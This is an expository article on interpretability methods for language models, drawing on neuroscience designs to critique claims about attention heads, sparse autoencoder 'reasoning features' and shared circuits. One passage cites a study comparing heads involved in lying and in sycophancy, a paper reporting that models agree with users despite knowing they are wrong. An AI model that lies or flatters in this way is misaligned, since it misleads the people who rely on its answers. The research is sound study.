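Conjunction can't remove anything that all the pairs share. *On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent network* combined nine studies of tasks as different as mental arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. It found brain areas active across them and noted that all nine require mental effort. If the task in every pair is harder than its control, a component that responds to difficulty will also pass.

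Some statistical tests for conjunction are also too lenient. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, treat a conjunction as a logical "and", which requires an effect in both task A and task B. A weaker test shows only that the results would be surprising if no task had an effect. The analysis of nine studies used this kind of test with a combined threshold of 0.0001, so each study needed only a p-value below the ninth root of 0.0001, about 0.36, which is far above the usual 0.05. A better method is to test each pair separately and require all of them to pass.

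### Graded difficulty and adaptation

A graded design varies a factor in several steps and tests whether the response changes with it. It avoids the assumption of pure insertion because no step adds a new process, but Moessnang notes that it still assumes the kind of processing stays the same throughout.

For a token-matching head, a researcher could vary how many digits of a four-digit number match an earlier number. If the head performs a general matching operation, its response should rise with the number of matching digits, even when there is nothing to check. To test for checking, the researcher could keep the matches constant and vary how many additions the model has to redo. A rising response would be some evidence that the head takes part in checking, but extra additions also make the text longer, which could itself explain the rise. The test also assumes that the kind of processing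 stays the same, and with too many additions the model may guess instead of calculating.

The shape of the curve may also have more than one explanation. Friston describes an experiment in which words appeared for 150 to 750 milliseconds. Activity in a visual area rose with duration, but less steeply at longer durations. People may have paid extra attention to very brief words, or the area may have adapted to longer ones. For an attention head, the explanation may be simpler. A head that already gives 90% of its attention to one earlier copy can't give twice as much when there are two. The attention scores, which the model later converts to weights, don't have this ceiling.

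Researchers can combine a graded factor, such as speed, with another, such as the task. In a second experiment that Friston describes, people either repeated a letter they heard or thought of a word beginning with it, at various speeds. As speed increased, activity in one part of the temporal cortex rose when people repeated letters and fell when they thought of words. Averaging the two tasks could have hidden both effects.

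Adaptation designs rely on the tendency of a brain region to respond less to something it has just processed. Moessnang gives the example of famous faces seen for the first and second time. If the response falls as much for a different photograph of the same person as for a repeat of the same photograph, the region probably treats the two photographs as equivalent. A weaker response could also mean that people paid less attention the second time.

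This doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a trained model doesn't fatigue with use. Its response at each position depends only on the text so far. A repeated token can affect a head only through the earlier copy, and a token-matching head responds to earlier copies, so its response would rise instead of falling. But researchers can test which inputs a head treats as equivalent. A head that links 13 to an earlier 13 but not to "thirteen" or "XIII" probably matches tokens, while one that links all three may represent the quantity.

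### Testing "reasoning features"

Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" in sparse autoencoders. Some compare step-by-step reasoning with other text, which is a form of subtraction. Others look for features that are active near words typical of reasoning.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) chose ten words that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, and scored 65,536 features in a DeepSeek reasoning model by how concentrated their activity was around those words. They then inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46. Amplifying one of these raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. The researchers also report that the features were absent from models without reasoning training.

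Those results are consistent with features for either reasoning or the words that accompany it. Training a model to reason teaches it to write "wait" and "alternatively" more often, and writing such words may lead it to reconsider an answer.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested these explanations. By its criteria, a genuine reasoning feature must meet three conditions. It must respond reliably to text that involves reasoning and much less to other text. It must not respond to other text merely because it contains phrases common in reasoning. Its response must also stay about the same when the reasoning is reworded but its logic is unchanged.

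They started with a contrast like those in earlier studies. They took 64-token excerpts from two collections of reasoning and from general web text, recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt, and ranked the features by Cohen's d, usually keeping the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which covered six models, several layers, both collections and, in two cases, a different ranking measure. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the selected features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features distinguished reasoning from web text.

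The researchers then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted three of them, or one or two short phrases, into web text. The altered text still contained no reasoning, but between 45% and 90% of the features in the main configurations responded to it. Across the 1,400 features in these configurations, about 44% showed a large effect (a d of at least 0.8), 12% a medium one and 18% a small one. A small effect could be a d of only 0.2 (an AUC of about 0.56), so some of these features hardly responded.

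In one layer of a Gemma model, the inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few very strong responses seem to account for much of the rise in the average, and the tokens do not fully reproduce the usual response to reasoning.

This experiment also lacks a matched control with three unrelated tokens inserted. The comparison texts had nothing inserted, so the experiment can't distinguish a feature that responds to these particular words from one that responds to any out-of-place words.

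### Counterexamples from a language model

The remaining 364 features in the main configurations did not respond meaningfully to the tokens. Ma and colleagues studied 248 of them, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature and reworded the reasoning so that it should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three successful examples of each kind.

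An ordinary text counted as a success if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning. A reworded text counted only if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini also made the final judgement about each feature from the measured activations and the examples. It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases.

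One feature in a Gemma model responded to a passage about dividing 17 candies between two children, which included the words "First, I should consider the division itself". It also responded to bookshelf assembly instructions written in the same first-person style, but barely responded when Gemini reworded the candy problem without that style. The feature seems to respond to a person describing what they need to do next. Another feature responded to phrases such as "to reach" and "need to", including in a recipe for chocolate cake.

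### Why sparsity might favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. A simple cue that recurs in every piece of reasoning needs only one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and may need many entries, which the autoencoder's training discourages.

In their model, a reasoning vector is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

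where v₁ is the direction for the cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions at right angles to it. The autoencoder chooses coefficients z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here W contains all k directions, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets the penalty for using them. The best solution moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coefficient whose absolute value is below λ/2 to exactly zero.

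Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 other directions and λ is 0.6. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.7. The coefficients for the other directions have a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all of them are below the cut-off of 0.3 and become zero. The cue and the variation are equally large in total, but the autoencoder keeps about half of the cue's squared length and, by the theorem in the paper, less than 0.3% of the variation's.

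This shows that sparsity can favour cues even when the dictionary contains every direction it needs, but not that this happened in the models tested. Real reasoning may consist of reusable steps, such as carrying a digit, and an autoencoder could represent each step with a single feature. The researchers describe their model as a simplification that motivates their experiments.

### Whether the definition is too strict

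Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features selected using a contrast. Their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features.

Their definition is a fair test of whether a feature should be called a "reasoning feature", because a reader would expect such a feature to respond to reasoning in any wording and to little else. But it doesn't reliably show whether a feature contributes to reasoning. On the general-operation account, a feature might help the model plan the next step in both a proof and a recipe. That feature would fail the definition because it responds to the recipe, even though the model might need it for the proof.

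Some of the counterexamples also depend on what counts as reasoning. One text labelled non-reasoning describes someone working out which car tyre looks low, which a defender could call practical reasoning. Some rewordings replace a person's deliberation with a plain statement of the conclusion, so the feature may have stopped activating because the reasoning was gone. As in the dispute over the fusiform face area, the answer depends partly on definitions the two sides don't share.

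The search for counterexamples is also a strict test. Finding three counterexamples in up to ten rounds shows that exceptions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. A feature for dogs might fail because it also responds to three carefully written passages about wolves. Ma and colleagues do not report testing whether a feature with a well-established meaning can pass the procedure, which would be useful to know.

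A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Amplifying three features in a Gemma model, one at a time, left the AIME score unchanged for one feature and lowered it for the other two. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the score fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so amplifying the features may simply have disrupted the model's output.

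Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Ma and colleagues included Galichin's autoencoder in their tests, and there too most of the selected features responded to inserted tokens. None of the 40 features examined further passed. But Ma and colleagues selected the features with their own contrast, so they did not specifically test the 46 that Galichin's team had chosen. Inserting tokens for those 46 would test the original claim more directly.

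Several of the same researchers have since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some parts kept random values or stayed close to them. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on an automated test of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A feature can therefore look interpretable without being good evidence of how the model works, though this doesn't show that the 46 features are meaningless.

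### Faults in the controls

Differences in length and format can be enough to separate two sets of texts. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that had earned a low one. Features selected to distinguish the two sets separated them clearly, but the high-reward texts were also longer (a median of 1,211 words, against 453) and more often had a boxed final answer (99%, against 69%).

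A classifier using only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had ended reached an AUC of 0.70, although this varied considerably between tests. Another, using words and short phrases, reached about 0.83. The researchers concluded that their features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete rather than how good the reasoning was.

Researchers can run this kind of classifier before they study any component. If it distinguishes the task texts from the controls by length or format, a component might distinguish them the same way. A score near 0.5 is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a cue that the classifier couldn't use.

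Tokenization causes less visible differences. Some models split 13 into two tokens and others treat it as one, while "thirteen" may take a different number of tokens. Changing a number can therefore shift the position of everything after it or change how many tokens there are to match. Researchers should compare the tokens as well as the words.

Difficulty should be controlled separately, because a comparison task is often harder than the original. One option is to choose items on which the model is equally accurate in both tasks, as Yovel and Kanwisher did when they tested people on faces and houses. If the model gets nearly everything right, the tasks can still differ in difficulty despite similar accuracy, so it is useful to also compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

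The most damaging fault is a template in which the cue always accompanies the property under test, as in the arithmetic prompts where every wrong solution contained a mismatch. More prompts of the same kind will not separate the two, so the researcher has to add cases where one occurs without the other, such as solutions that repeat the same wrong number. In a small set of prompts, a cue can also accompany the property by accident. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) selected features for different kinds of statement using 85 prompts, and warns that a few surface patterns could explain why the features look so specific.

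## Observing the component outside the task that named it

A designed experiment can only test explanations that the researcher has already thought of. A head that links repeated numbers in arithmetic might also link the two halves of a long word, but testing it only on arithmetic problems would not show this. To find such uses, researchers run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and see where the component is active.

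### From ranked examples to a description

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample the kinds of text the model normally reads, such as web pages, conversations and computer code, without selecting for the task.
2. Rank the examples by how strongly the component acts on them.
3. Read examples from the whole range, including those on which the component is barely active.
4. Write a description precise enough for someone else to predict when the component will act.
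5. Check those predictions on examples that played no part in writing the description.

For attention heads, ranking by attention alone can be misleading. The weights must add up to 1, so when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, it often attends to the start of the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a head in Llama-3.2-3B that attends 7.9 times as much to the opening token as to the rest of the prompt. The length of the vector the head adds is again a safer measure, because it also depends on what the head copies.

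Reading only the strongest examples can make a description look far more accurate than it is. Suppose a head is strongly active on 100 passages and weakly active on another 900, and repeated numbers occur in 90 of the strong examples and 180 of the weak ones. The description "links repeated numbers" then fits 90% of the strong examples but 27% of all 1,000.

The check on new examples should measure both how many of the passages that activate the component fit the description and how many of the passages that fit the description activate the component. The description "responds to text" would score perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the second.

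### Three behaviours or one

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to apply this kind of inspection to attention heads, and tried it on several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including the "line width" head mentioned earlier. That head links line breaks, the two tokens of a year, and the pieces of long words. It might treat all three alike, even though they look like separate behaviours to a reader, because different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a model.

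To test this, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, the line breaks, years and word pieces formed separate clusters. They had labelled the pairs with fixed rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the clusters.

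Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. Clusters can differ in ways that don't affect the head's attention, and real differences can lie in directions that PCA leaves out. A more direct test would be to build three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for the line width head.

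Even a clear behaviour can have limits that don't show up in the examples. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into a 1 and a three-digit number, and the head seemed to link the two parts for all of these years. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

### The "answer selection" head

Earlier work found an attention head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. None of this head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare, so a model would be unlikely to have a head used only for them.

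The head's attention patterns were hard to interpret, and PCA produced one continuous cloud with no clusters. The researchers therefore examined which features made the head attend from one position to another. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention score is

score = (W_Q h(t)) · (W_K h(t′))

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. If each vector h is a sum of features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The largest contributions show what the head is matching.

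In a multiple-choice question, a feature for being about to answer matched a feature for the correct answer. In a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, different features played the equivalent roles. In all three cases, the head copied forward something that the text had marked as relevant and the model was about to produce.

The examples used entirely different features. The multiple-choice query feature, for example, never occurred with the sentiment key feature. So although the head appears to perform one general operation, it might have many separate behaviours that resemble one another.

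Comparing features through the head's weights helps distinguish these possibilities. Two features can point in unrelated directions in the model's vectors but become similar after multiplication by W_K. For example, the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, but a W_K that turns (x, y, z) into (x + y, z) maps both to (1, 0), so they have the same effect on the head's attention scores.

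The researchers found that the features closest to the "correct answer" feature were other kinds of relevant content, most of them not specific to multiple choice. The result was similar on the query side. But for a year feature in the line width head, the closest features were all about years. So the answer selection head seems to group many kinds of relevant content together, while the line width head keeps years separate from its other behaviours.

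Luger and colleagues think the answer selection head probably has a single behaviour, but they studied only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test across a dataset. "Retrieves whatever is marked as relevant" is hard to prove wrong unless "marked" can be defined without looking at where the head attends. It is still a better description than "answer selection", which predicts almost none of the head's activity in ordinary text.

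### A description that works better in controlled sentences

A third head attends mainly between names of places and people. Two examples suggested that it favors pairs with a weaker connection. The head attended from the Knicks to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from the Nets, the team he is better known for. In a sentence the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from Madrid to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did.

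They named the behaviour "same-set suppression" and tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all five are in a certain country, although only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

This effect comes from the head's weights. In the model's vectors, a country and its cities are somewhat similar (average cosine similarity 0.17). After the query and key weights are applied, the similarity is −0.47, so the country's query steers attention away from its cities. For cities in other countries, the similarity is close to zero.

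The description fits ordinary text less well. Some of the head's examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places.

One example shows why tokens alone can be a poor guide. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. That supports the rule, but it also suggests that something else made the attention from "Ivory" unusually strong.

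The 98% result on the controlled sentences shows that the rule works where it applies. This is compatible with the untidy examples because the result doesn't measure how much of the head's activity the rule covers, which only the sample of ordinary text can show.

### Heads that two tasks share

Inspecting heads one by one is slow. Another approach is to find the circuit for each of several tasks and see which components the circuits share.

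*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In the first, the model has to work out who receives something in a sentence. In the second, the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The paper uses path patching, a version of activation patching in which the replaced activation affects only chosen later components.

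In both circuits, some heads detect that a name or an object has occurred before, and "mover heads" later copy a word from the text as the answer. Between these steps, the name task uses "inhibition heads", which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. The colour task uses "content gatherer heads", which pass on which object the question is about.

Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. The circuits for two other tasks overlapped much less with these. Only 3 of the 18 components for predicting a later year were also in the name circuit, as were 4 of the 16 for naming a country's capital. But the four shared by the capital and name circuits were all mover heads, as we would expect if copying is a general operation.

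Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the inhibition heads could do the same job in the colour task, where the model's accuracy was 49.6%. Forcing these heads to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 81.5%. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when they also redirected a head that makes whatever it attends to less likely. The researchers had to supply the wrong colours, so the higher scores don't show that the model could find them itself. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, which is better evidence that the inhibition heads can do the same job in both tasks.

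The overlap was smaller in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet several of GPT2-XL's top heads for the name task also acted as mover heads on the colour task. A larger model may have several heads that perform the same operation and use different ones in different tasks, so low overlap doesn't show that two tasks use different operations.

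### Thresholds and chance

Every component has some score for its importance in a task, so the researcher has to choose where the circuit stops. A looser threshold includes more components, and larger sets share more of them by chance. If one circuit contains n₁ of a model's N heads and another contains n₂, and both are random, the probability that they share exactly k heads is

P(k) = C(n₂, k) · C(N − n₂, n₁ − k) / C(N, n₁)

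where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its average is n₁n₂/N. The table shows what to expect in a model with 1,000 heads. Overlap is the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set, also known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union.

| Heads kept for each task | Shared by chance | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
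| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% |
| 500 | 250 | 33% |

An overlap of 20% would be striking with ten heads per task, but lower than chance with 500.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads involved in lying with those involved in sycophancy, is a good example of how to report overlap. It keeps the top √N heads for each task, so chance alone would give about one shared head in a model of any size. It also compares the overlap with that of random sets drawn layer by layer. This is a stricter test because the important heads for many tasks are in similar layers and would overlap more often than heads drawn from the whole model.

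Tied scores can inflate the overlap between two circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two versions of a small model that predicts steps in formal proofs. The top ten heads overlapped heavily under a fixed selection rule, but much less when they broke ties at random. If many heads have the same score and the software always takes the lowest-numbered ones, two lists can agree for reasons unrelated to the model.

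### Studies that found less sharing

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) reported distinct sets of heads for three tasks in Gemma-9B: judging grammar, checking equations and checking the answers to word problems. They searched for small sets where, after the whole set was removed, restoring any ten of its heads would recover at least a quarter of the lost performance. They measured performance by how well a simple classifier could separate correct examples from incorrect ones using the model's final-layer vectors. They ran the search 20 times and compared the heads it selected most often.

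The results depended on the threshold. At a 50% cut-off, grammar and equations overlapped by about 20%, more than equations and word problems did. At 75%, equations and word problems overlapped slightly more, at about 10% against 9%. At 95%, the tasks barely overlapped, and the researchers concluded that each has its own "super-heads".

This is weak evidence for task-specific heads. Stricter cut-offs leave smaller sets of heads, which reduces the overlap expected by chance, and the study gives no chance level. Word problems had no dominant super-heads, so little overlap was possible at the strictest cut-off. The selected heads also varied between searches for the same task, which suggests that several sets would work equally well. The classifier, like any probe, may detect information that the model doesn't use for its answer.

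Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks in five models. Five of the tasks were "formal" tasks about the structure of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were "functional" tasks, such as naming a capital city. The researchers compared the connections between components instead of the components themselves, and included enough connections to recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

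The median overlap between two circuits was 0.11, and it was only slightly higher between two formal tasks (0.15). The name and colour tasks and a task about tracking objects in boxes had an average overlap of 0.27. This is well below the 78% Merullo and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and counted different things. Two circuits can share most of their heads but connect them differently.

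Differences in size also limit the overlap. On average, the verb-agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections and the colour circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.006, so the observed overlap of 0.11 is low but far above chance.

Hanna and colleagues therefore also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered. The median recovery was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different types. Clustering these results also separated the two types. So circuits for similar tasks can partly replace one another even when they contain mostly different connections.

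### Components that every task needs

A component that two tasks share may perform an operation that both require, or the model may need it for any text. Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP layer was in every circuit. Leaving out the connections common to all the tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Li and Subramani studied this problem with six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers overlapped heavily even when the tasks were unrelated. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP layers. The other three were heads. One attended mostly to the start of the text, and two attended to whichever tokens mattered in the task.

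They argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a fair objection to relying on a single pair of tasks, but it applies less to the 78% figure, which counted only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also found far less overlap with their two additional tasks. An unrelated task serves as a control here, as houses did in the experiments on faces.

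The same task can also serve as a control. Li and Subramani found circuits with two methods, and the two circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task. If a study reports an overlap of 0.2 between two tasks, readers need to know how much the circuits from two searches on the same task would overlap.

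Varying the inputs within a task can help identify the stable part of a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits from different sets of inputs shared a core, which contained more previous-token heads than expected by chance. In the language model Pythia-1.4b, this core included all 25 heads with the usual attention pattern of an induction head.

### Gaze heads and the steps around them

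Overlap doesn't show what a shared component contributes or when. A component may be essential to a task but perform only one step of it, as with "gaze heads" in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) found these heads by observing attention while a model described comic-book panels. The heads attend to the part of the image that the model is describing, and redirecting their attention changes what it describes. A plausible interpretation is that the heads determine what the model describes next.

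Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced the rest of the process in Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave the model a row of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They found several steps:

- **Binding.** Heads at the word "star" match it to a panel and record the panel's location.
- **Relay.** Other heads carry that location to the position where the model will answer.
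- **Selection.** If several panels match, the model picks the next one it hasn't yet reported. No small set of heads does this.
- **Reading.** Gaze heads follow the location back to the image and retrieve what is there.
- **Language.** Later heads supply the language of the question, and the last MLP layers produce the word.

To identify the heads that read the image, the researchers copied queries between runs. Suppose the star is in panel 5 of the first image and panel 2 of the second. When they replaced the queries of 32 heads in the second run with those from the first, the model gave the letter in panel 5 of the second image in 74.0% of cases, so the heads had followed the location in the copied queries. Replacing the queries of random heads from the same layers never had this effect.

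Of these 32 heads, 23 were among the top 100 in the earlier study. Two sets of those sizes drawn at random from the model's 1,152 heads would share about three. The earlier gaze heads therefore seem to belong mainly to the reading step. Redirecting them changes the description because they act after the model has selected a panel, not because they select it.

"Gaze head" is still a reasonable name for a head that reads from a given place in an image, but the name covers heads that retrieve different things. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated the search with shapes or drawn objects instead of letters, they found a partly different set of heads.

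The binding heads give clearer evidence of a general operation. The same 16 heads worked when the question was about a colour instead of a shape. After the model wrote a letter, they also matched that letter to its panel, which is how the model keeps track of its place in a list. Both finding a panel and keeping track of a place in a list require matching something in the text to a location in the image.

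### A brain system that many tasks use

The multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that respond to many kinds of difficult task, is a well-studied example of a general-purpose system in the brain. Much of the early evidence for it came from activation maps averaged over groups of people. Because the exact area a task activates varies from person to person, two tasks can overlap in the averaged maps even if they activate separate areas in every individual.

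Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this by analysing each person separately. They selected voxels with a localizer that compared reading lists of non-words with reading sentences, because remembering non-words is harder. They then measured those voxels in six other tasks, each with a hard and an easy version. The tasks involved words, numbers or locations, and required people to calculate, remember things or suppress a habitual response.

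Most of the regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. One of the seven was the localizer, which the researchers scored on separate data. As a check, they applied the same procedure to parts of the temporal lobes outside the network. The few voxels it selected there did not respond more to the hard version of any other task, so the procedure doesn't produce general-purpose regions wherever researchers apply it.

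If the localizer is reversed to select voxels that respond more to sentences than to non-words, it picks out language regions. These respond weakly or not at all to the other difficult tasks, even though some lie next to multiple-demand regions. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found both kinds of region within Broca's area, in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. A researcher who treated Broca's area as one component would have called it polysemantic, even though the smaller regions within it had clearer roles. Attention heads and MLP layers may also be too large to describe as single units.

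*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) used data from 449 people and three comparisons between tasks to identify a core of ten areas in each hemisphere. This is strong evidence that many tasks use the same regions, but it doesn't establish what the regions compute. They might maintain the current goal, direct attention or monitor for mistakes, all of which become more important as a task gets harder.

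The regions may not even handle every task in the same way. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that these regions represent a rule differently depending on whether it applies to sounds or images. Similarly, the answer selection head is active in many kinds of text but matches different features in each. A component can be active in many tasks without performing the same computation in all of them.

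## Removing or altering the component

A component can be active during a task without contributing to it, so researchers also remove components and measure what the model can no longer do. A head isn't necessarily specific to a task just because removing it damages only that task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how wrong this inference can be by applying it to a microprocessor, which engineers fully understand.

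"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, running three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The study disabled each of the processor's 3,510 transistors in turn by fixing it in the "on" state, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

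Those 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as one that adds binary digits, and are unlikely to matter only for the game used to find them. Someone who knew nothing about processors might still label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Testing more games would expose some of these mistakes but wouldn't show what any transistor does.

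Jonas and Kording suggest controlling the exact code the processor runs. If the processor performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, disabling transistors would show which ones are necessary for that operation. For a language model, the equivalent is choosing test tasks by the operations they require.

### Relevance without a specific role

Removing a component can even stop a behaviour that doesn't use any information from it. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between causal relevance and causal role with an experiment on zebra finches. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a brain region that sends excitatory signals to HVC, a region essential for song. When they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs became disordered and resembled the babbling of young birds. When they destroyed Nif permanently,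 the birds started singing again two days later and sang much as before, without any practice.

Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Activity there dropped sharply when the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, then recovered over the following hours and days, as did the song. Silencing Nif had disrupted HVC by suddenly removing its usual input. The song depended on a properly working HVC, but not on any information that only Nif could provide.

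Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, call a region "permissive" if other regions need its activity but not information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information that the task uses. They first silenced the primary visual cortex of mice on a third of trials, which made the mice much worse at detecting faint patterns. The mice largely recovered when the researchers silenced it throughout every session, but got worse again when they went back to silencing it on a third of trials.

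The mice did not cope with the final stage, although they should have if they had recovered because other regions had adjusted to the missing input. The researchers concluded that the visual cortex is instructive, and that mice normally rely on it but can use other regions when they have to.

A language model's weights don't change while it runs, so it can't recover over several days. But researchers can test for a permissive role in a simpler way. A component's output on an input x is

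output(x) = average output + deviation(x)

Setting the output to zero removes both the average and the deviation from it. Replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation, which carries information about the input. If zeroing a head ruins the model's verdicts but replacing its output with the average does no harm, then later layers depend on the head's average output but not on the information it carries about the input.

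Averaging over texts in which the model checks answers keeps whatever the head always adds during checking, such as a signal that a check is under way. Averaging over ordinary text mostly removes that signal too.

### Choosing tasks and controls

An ablation experiment is more informative if the tasks separate the supposed operation from the role in the component's name. For a head that may match numbers, the procedure is:

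1. Write down the supposed operation and choose the tasks before seeing any results.
2. Ablate the head and test the named task, such as checking a total against an earlier copy.
3. Test tasks that share the operation but not the role, such as finding an order number that appears twice.
4. Test tasks that share neither, such as judging whether a film review is positive.
5. Repeat all the tests with random heads matched for layer and size of output.

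Matching matters because removing any head that adds a long vector will disturb later layers, whatever the head does. The damage may also depend on how many layers follow. The three CountDown heads are all in layer 17, which has 13 other heads. Those 13 form 286 sets of three, so a researcher could test every set and report how many cause as much damage when removed as the original three. If none of the other heads has a large enough output, the researcher could instead add a random vector of the same length as the one removed.

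The following table is invented. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when a researcher removes one head.

| Head removed | Check a total | Find a repeated order number | Judge a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| Head B | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| Head C | 3 | 36 | 2 |
| Matched random heads, average | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Head A matters in both tasks that require matching and hardly matters in the one that doesn't, as the general-operation account predicts. But both matching tasks also involve reading numbers, so the head might only bring in digits for other heads to compare. A task with numbers but no matching, such as naming the larger of two prices, would test this.

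### Single and double dissociations

Removing head B damages checking but not the search for repeated numbers. This is a single dissociation, meaning that the damage affects one task and spares another. It counts against the idea that head B performs a matching operation both tasks depend on, but head B could still be task-specific or gated. Checking might also be the more fragile task. Removing the matched random heads harms both tasks equally, which makes this less likely, but the effects are too small to show how either task would respond to more serious damage.

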